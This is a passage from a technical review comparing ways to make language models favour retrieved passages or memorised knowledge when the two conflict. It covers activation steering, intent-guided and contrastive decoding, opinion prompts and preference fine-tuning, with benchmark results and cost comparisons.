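In Ma and colleagues' tests, CoRect beat the unedited model in all 24 combinations of four models and six datasets. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised exact match from 61% to 79% on NQ-Swap and from 69% to 71% on ordinary Natural Questions, so unlike SpARE, it showed no damage on questions without conflict. But when Li and colleagues ran CoRect on Qwen3-8B, average F1 fell from 75 to 61. Different prompts or untuned settings might explain the drop. Anyone applying CoRect to a new model should first test it on questions without conflict.

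CoRect adapts the layers and the word to each input, but it always promotes a word that the passage supports, even when the passage is false. The second run of the model also makes each token slower to produce, although caching reduces the delay.

### Taking the trust policy from the user

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, let the user's request influence which source to favour. Their method, intent-guided decoding, edits output probabilities rather than activations, but the same decision could set the sign and strength of a steering vector. For each token it compares the probabilities under the user's own prompt, $p_{\text{user}}$, under a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, $p_{\text{ctx}}$, and under prompts with no passage, $p_{\text{mem}}$:

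$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{user}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}}{p_{\text{mem}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ favours the context and a negative one favours memory. Suppose the model gives London 80% and Paris 20% on the user's prompt, 90% and 10% on the context prompt, and 10% and 90% on the memory prompts. With $\lambda = -0.5$, London falls to 31% and Paris rises to 69%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, London rises to 97%.

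The method sets $\lambda$ to zero when the context and memory probabilities are similar, so most tokens are unaffected. Otherwise, the sign of $\lambda$ depends first on the user's instruction. The prior in favour of the context is 0.9 if the user asks for an answer strictly from the passage, and 0.3 if the user asks for the truth and warns that the passage may mislead. The method then gives more weight to a source, either context or memory, if its probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. Finally, it reduces the size of $\lambda$ if the passage doesn't clearly support its answer, or if three differently worded closed-book prompts give different answers. A separate filter skips these steps and outputs the memorised answer when the evidence for it is very strong.

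With the method, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the right answer on 74% of misleading passages when users asked for the truth, up from 30% with the same instruction alone. Accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 86% to 81%. When users asked the model to follow the passage, it gave the passage's answer on 90% of the misleading passages, up from 82%. The instruction is an important part of the method, since without the instruction's prior the 74% fell to 63% and the 90% to 83%.

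When Jin and colleagues raised the maximum size of $\lambda$, the model resisted false passages better but used true ones less. They suggest learning a suitable strength for each example, which is roughly what SPARK does inside the network.

### Information that the activations may not hold

A model's activations depend only on its weights and its prompt, so a classifier or gate that reads the activations cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same prompt but call for different answers. For example, a web page's statement that Argentina are the men's football world champions was true before the 2026 final and false after it. If the model's training ended before the final and the prompt includes neither the page's date nor the current date, the activations are identical in both cases.

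The activations may well encode how strongly the model has memorized a fact, whether the passage contradicts it, and how authoritative the passage sounds. All of these can mislead. A model with outdated training data can have strongly memorized Argentina as the answer, and in intent-guided decoding all three closed-book prompts would produce that answer. A user who asked for the truth could then get Argentina even when the passage correctly names Spain. Jin and colleagues' tests don't isolate this case, because their misleading passages are always wrong and they don't select their ordinary questions for strongly memorized but outdated answers.

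SPARK's separation of right and wrong passages needs the same caution, because a gate could learn to detect leftover clues to the original answer in constructed passages rather than unreliability. A stronger test would use real documents from before and after a fact changed, matched for style and length, and check whether the gate still follows the newer one.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of which source to trust may not be binary, and mention using another model as a critic. A critic would help most if it knew something the first model didn't, such as from newer training data or documents it could look up. The application around the model often has useful information too, such as when it fetched a page, whether the page came from a trusted database or an open web search, and whether the user asked for a summary or a fact. A developer can put these details in the prompt,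 where they can influence the activations, or use them to set the steering direction before the model runs.

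## Comparing steering with prompting, decoding methods and fine-tuning

A developer can use the prompt to ask the model to answer from its context or from memory, and a plain request may be enough. Other options are to change the decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into words, or to fine-tune the model. Anand and colleagues compared all of these with steering on ConFiQA. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single-hop questions, a better prompt worked as well as a steering vector, and fine-tuning combined with that prompt worked best.

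### How the alternatives work

The ordinary prompt in that study only tells the model to use the context. The *opinion prompt* also attributes the passage to Bob and asks for the answer in his opinion. If Bob states that the capital of France is London, London becomes the correct answer, so the passage no longer conflicts with what the model remembers. This suits a user who wants to know what a document claims, but not one who wants to know the actual capital of France.

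A prompt can also contain worked examples. To demonstrate following the context, Zhao and colleagues paired altered passages with the altered answers.

*Contrastive decoding* runs the model with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference. In context-aware decoding (CAD), one of the versions Zhao and colleagues tested, the score of a possible next token $y$ for question $x$ and passage $c$ is

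$$(1+\alpha)\log P(y\mid c,x) - \alpha\log P(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives London 40% and Paris 60% with the passage, and London 5% and Paris 95% without it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, London's probability with the passage rises to 70%. Intent-guided decoding uses the same formula when the user's prompt and the context prompt are identical. COIECD, the version Anand and colleagues tested, adds a check for conflict so that it intervenes only when necessary.

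A negative $\alpha$ favours memory, and $\alpha = -1$ gives exactly the model's answer without the passage. The simplest way to get Paris is therefore to delete the passage. Zhao and colleagues leave this baseline out of their main comparison. Any method for steering towards memory should have to outperform deletion or work where deletion is impossible, for example because the user also needs other facts from the document.

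ContextDPO, which Bi and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the weights. It applies direct preference optimisation to pairs of replies, one that follows the passage ($y^+$) and one that keeps to memory ($y^-$). If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the original, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

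where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the original model. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the faithful reply gains probability relative to the other one.

### The ConFiQA results

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of context answers for single-hop questions, multi-hop questions with one false fact, and multi-hop questions with several false facts, in that order. Anand and colleagues did not test COIECD or ContextDPO on the 70B model.

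| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 35.3 / 30.2 / 12.5 | 58.9 / 29.3 / 19.7 | 47.3 / 37.1 / 28.8 |
| COIECD | 35.5 / 34.1 / 14.8 | 62.1 / 32.9 / 25.9 | |
| Opinion prompt | 70.4 / 36.9 / 30.0 | 66.3 / 42.0 / 37.1 | 64.0 / 52.1 / 50.6 |
| ContextFocus vector | 70.9 / 54.5 / 53.3 | 67.8 / 40.5 / 35.1 | 65.9 / 47.3 / 40.9 |
| ContextDPO | 58.4 / 57.5 / 46.3 | 72.9 / 42.2 / 32.9 | |
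| Opinion prompt and COIECD | 69.7 / 41.9 / 36.6 | 71.0 / 45.0 / 42.5 | |
| Opinion prompt and vector | 77.5 / 48.9 / 48.6 | 75.1 / 51.4 / 50.6 | 74.7 / 54.5 / 53.4 |
| Opinion prompt and ContextDPO | 81.1 / 59.8 / 59.1 | 77.4 / 57.3 / 56.9 | |

Each figure comes from 1,500 questions, so a gap of less than about three points could be chance. The vector and the opinion prompt are within that margin in five of nine comparisons. The vector scores higher on both multi-hop sets in Llama-3.1-8B, by 18 and 23 points, and the prompt scores higher on both in Llama-3.1-70B, by 5 and 10. The larger model may be better at reasoning within Bob's beliefs, which the opinion prompt requires on multi-hop questions.

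The vector helps less when the prompt is already good. Averaged over the nine cases, it adds 20 points to the ordinary prompt but only 9.5 to the opinion prompt. On the two multi-hop sets in the 70B model, it adds less than 3 points.

Combining the prompt with the vector can also do worse than using the vector alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the opinion prompt to the vector lowers context answers by about 5 points on both multi-hop sets. Parametric answers hardly change, so answers from memory aren't replacing the lost context answers. With one false fact, the share of outputs that match neither answer rises from at least 29% to at least 36%. The prompt and the vector both favor the context, and together they may steer the model too strongly, much as a strength of 3 did. But the combination helps on single-hop questions, so excess strength can't be the whole explanation. Retuning the vector's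 strength with the opinion prompt in place would show how much of the loss comes from excess strength.

Fine-tuning with the opinion prompt has the highest score in all six columns where it appears. Its training data may explain part of this lead, because ContextDPO trained on 13,500 ConFiQA examples, while the vector came from NQ-Swap. Anand and colleagues also computed a vector from the same ConFiQA examples, which allows a closer comparison. That vector was weaker than the NQ-Swap one and scored 55.1, 43.6 and 25.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, so on matched data fine-tuning scores clearly higher on multi-hop questions.

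Comparing the methods by reluctance ratio can reverse this ranking. With the opinion prompt and several false facts, ContextDPO makes Llama-3.1-8B answer from context 10.5 points more often than the steering vector does, but its reluctance ratio is worse, at 23% compared with 17% for the vector.

### What each method costs

Computing the vector used 1,501 examples and took 0.22 hours on an A100 GPU, while ContextDPO used 13,500 examples and took 5.58 hours. Most of the difference in time comes from the amount of data. With 1,500 examples, fine-tuning takes 0.53 hours, and with 13,500, computing the vector takes 1.97. Anand and colleagues did not measure ContextDPO's performance after training on 1,500 examples, so their results don't establish that fine-tuning needs nine times as much data. Both methods require little data and computing time for a model that will serve many users.

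The extra computation needed for each answer matters more. COIECD runs the model three times per token, which raised the average decoding time from 1.91 to 5.00 seconds in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.16 to 4.25 seconds in Mistral. The steered Llama finished sooner than the unsteered one only because its replies were half as long. Per token, the steered Llama was about 30% slower and the steered Mistral about 10% slower. Some of this slowdown may be fixed overhead, which adds more time per token when replies are short. The opinion prompt adds a few input tokens.

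The choice of method often depends on what access to the model is available. Steering requires reading and changing activations, which in practice means running an open model or having the provider apply the steering. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a provider's training service. Contrastive decoding requires next-token probabilities, and prompting requires only sending text.

### How strong the prompts were in other studies

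The large leads that some papers report over prompting come from weak prompts. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on NQ-Swap, prompting with examples of answering from the passage raised context answers by 22 to 31 points, and SpARE was only 4 to 6 points ahead. On MacNoise, similar examples lowered context answers by 12 to 18 points. With Llama-3-8B, context answers fell from 69% to 52%, while SpARE reached 92%. Examples that demonstrate a behaviour shouldn't suppress it, so SpARE's 40-point lead on MacNoise is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good prompt. The study also didn't test a written instruction as a baseline. Instructions might have worked poorly on the base models it used, but a developer choosing a method today would usually start with an instruction-tuned model.

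In all three models, CAD was better at steering towards the context on NQ-Swap than every activation-editing method except SpARE, which beat it by 11 to 15 points.

The opinion prompt helped much less in an independent test than on ConFiQA. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) added it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four question sets, and accuracy rose by 2.5 to 8 points. In Mistral-7B, the change ranged from −1 to +2 points. The unsteered Llama already scored 63% to 70% on these sets, so it had less to gain than on ConFiQA. In Llama, CAD and COIECD did about as well as the prompt on three of the sets but lowered accuracy on the fourth, RealtimeQA, where some passages are irrelevant.

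The same study divided errors under conflict into memory errors, where the model answered from memory, and misreading errors, where it took a wrong answer from the passage. On the study's altered version of SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, a context-faithful prompt cut memory errors from 16.4% to 9% but raised misreading errors from 7.1% to 14.1%. A decoding method also cut memory errors to 9%, but it raised misreading errors to 16.4%, so the total went up. A score that counts only memory errors would show both methods as large improvements. None of the steering studies counts misreading errors separately, and a vector that encourages copying could plausibly cause them too.

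When the passage and memory agreed, the opinion prompt barely changed Llama's accuracy (−1 point on one set and +0.8 on another), whereas CAD lowered it by 2 and 4 points. SpARE lowered accuracy on such questions by an average of 15 points, though in different models and on different data.

More elaborate prompting can do much better than one sentence about Bob. Zhang and colleagues' FaithfulRAG has the model write down its own claims about the question, finds the parts of the passage that bear on those claims, and then prompts the model to reason about any discrepancy. This raised Llama's accuracy by 12 to 17 points over the plain prompt, without lowering it where there was no conflict. FaithfulRAG takes several model calls per question, so its compute use is closer to that of contrastive decoding than to that of an instruction.

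### What recent models do with an instruction alone

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, an instruction to use only the document worked almost perfectly, but an instruction to use memory was less reliable, especially on obscure subjects. When told to use memory, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still followed the false document on 12% of questions about the least popular subjects. On the more popular two thirds, they did so at most 3% of the time, which is one answer in each group of about 33. The models may have followed the document on obscure subjects because they had never learned the facts, rather than because they ignored the instruction.

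The open models followed instructions less often. Even on the most popular subjects, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document 27% of the time and DeepSeek V3 39%. A steering vector might have an effect on these models that an instruction can't, and their weights are available to test this.

These documents were single sentences, and a convincing passage may influence the answer more. Jeripity Venkata cites a result from *Task Matters* (2025) that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge fell from 89% to 34% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge. *Task Matters* also warns that making a model rely more on its context does harm on such tasks. This applies to steering vectors, prompts and fine-tuning, but only a fine-tuned model carries the preference for context into every request.

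A user may also want the model to say when a document conflicts with what it has learned. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models documents that contradicted professional knowledge in health, psychology and economics. Every model had shown that it knew the right answers. On multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned it in their reasoning but not in their answers. A prompt can ask a model to follow the document and mention any disagreement. Steering by one number along one direction can't express that request, and ContextFocus tends to remove such warnings. The study tested models without that request, so how well they would comply is still unknown.

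### General benchmarks

Tests of other behaviours mostly favour prompting. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues ranked prompting first and fine-tuning second. The only steering method they found competitive with either trains a single direction on labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the prompt baseline can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This is a good reason not to judge an SAE's quality by whether it beats a prompt, but the comparison is still relevant to someone choosing how to control a model, because they can make use of that training.

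Xu, Xu and colleagues (*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, 2026) found that the gap between steering and prompting depends on how specific the request is. They rated replies from 0 to 4 on a combination of the target behaviour, instruction-following and fluency. For broad goals such as sounding enthusiastic, steering Gemma-2-9B with a difference-of-means vector averaged 3.0, the same as prompting. For exact requirements such as including the word "hooray", steering averaged 0.1 and prompting 3.1. Choosing between context and memory is a broad goal, so a vector should compete best on this kind of task. It should compete less well on a much more specific policy, such as "use the document for prices but not for medical claims".

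Steering may also improve by copying what prompts do. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, unlike a vector added equally at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to predict the steering strength for each token, and this method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering a model's persona. Nobody has yet reported the same test for steering a model to answer from its context or from memory.

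### When each method is a reasonable choice

It is sensible to try an instruction first, and the opinion prompt is worth trying when the user wants to know what a document claims. If the user wants an answer from memory and needs nothing in the passage, the application can leave it out.

Steering is reasonable when the developer runs an open model and a well-tested prompt still fails, as it may with a base model or with an open model that keeps following a false document. It also suits applications that need to change the balance between context and memory from one request to the next, and Ostermann and colleagues similarly recommend it for contextual or temporary changes. The multi-hop scores of Llama-3.1-8B are the best evidence that steering can produce behaviour that a prompt doesn't, but the 70B model's scores show that this may not hold for other models.

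Fine-tuning is the better choice when the application should always follow its documents, such as a service that answers only from a company's manuals, and thousands of training examples are available. Contrastive decoding is harder to recommend because, on ConFiQA, COIECD changed the rate of context answers by between −1 and +7 points and made replies several times slower. It is still an option for someone who has the output probabilities but can't edit activations or train the model.

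### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Equal tuning effort matters most for a fair comparison. Anand and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of their vector but tried only one wording of the opinion prompt. A better test would tune each method on the same questions, with a similar number of attempts, and would tune the settings of combined methods jointly. It would also use the same examples, at several sample sizes, to build the vector and fine-tune the model, so that differences in data aren't mistaken for differences between the methods.

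The test set should include questions where the passage doesn't conflict with the model's memory and questions that call for an answer from memory. For the memory questions, deleting the passage gives a baseline. The scores should count misreadings separately. Using a language model as the judge is risky, because *Task Matters* found that the judge's own memory may bias its verdicts when the text contradicts that memory. People should therefore check a sample of the labels, drawn equally from each method's outputs.
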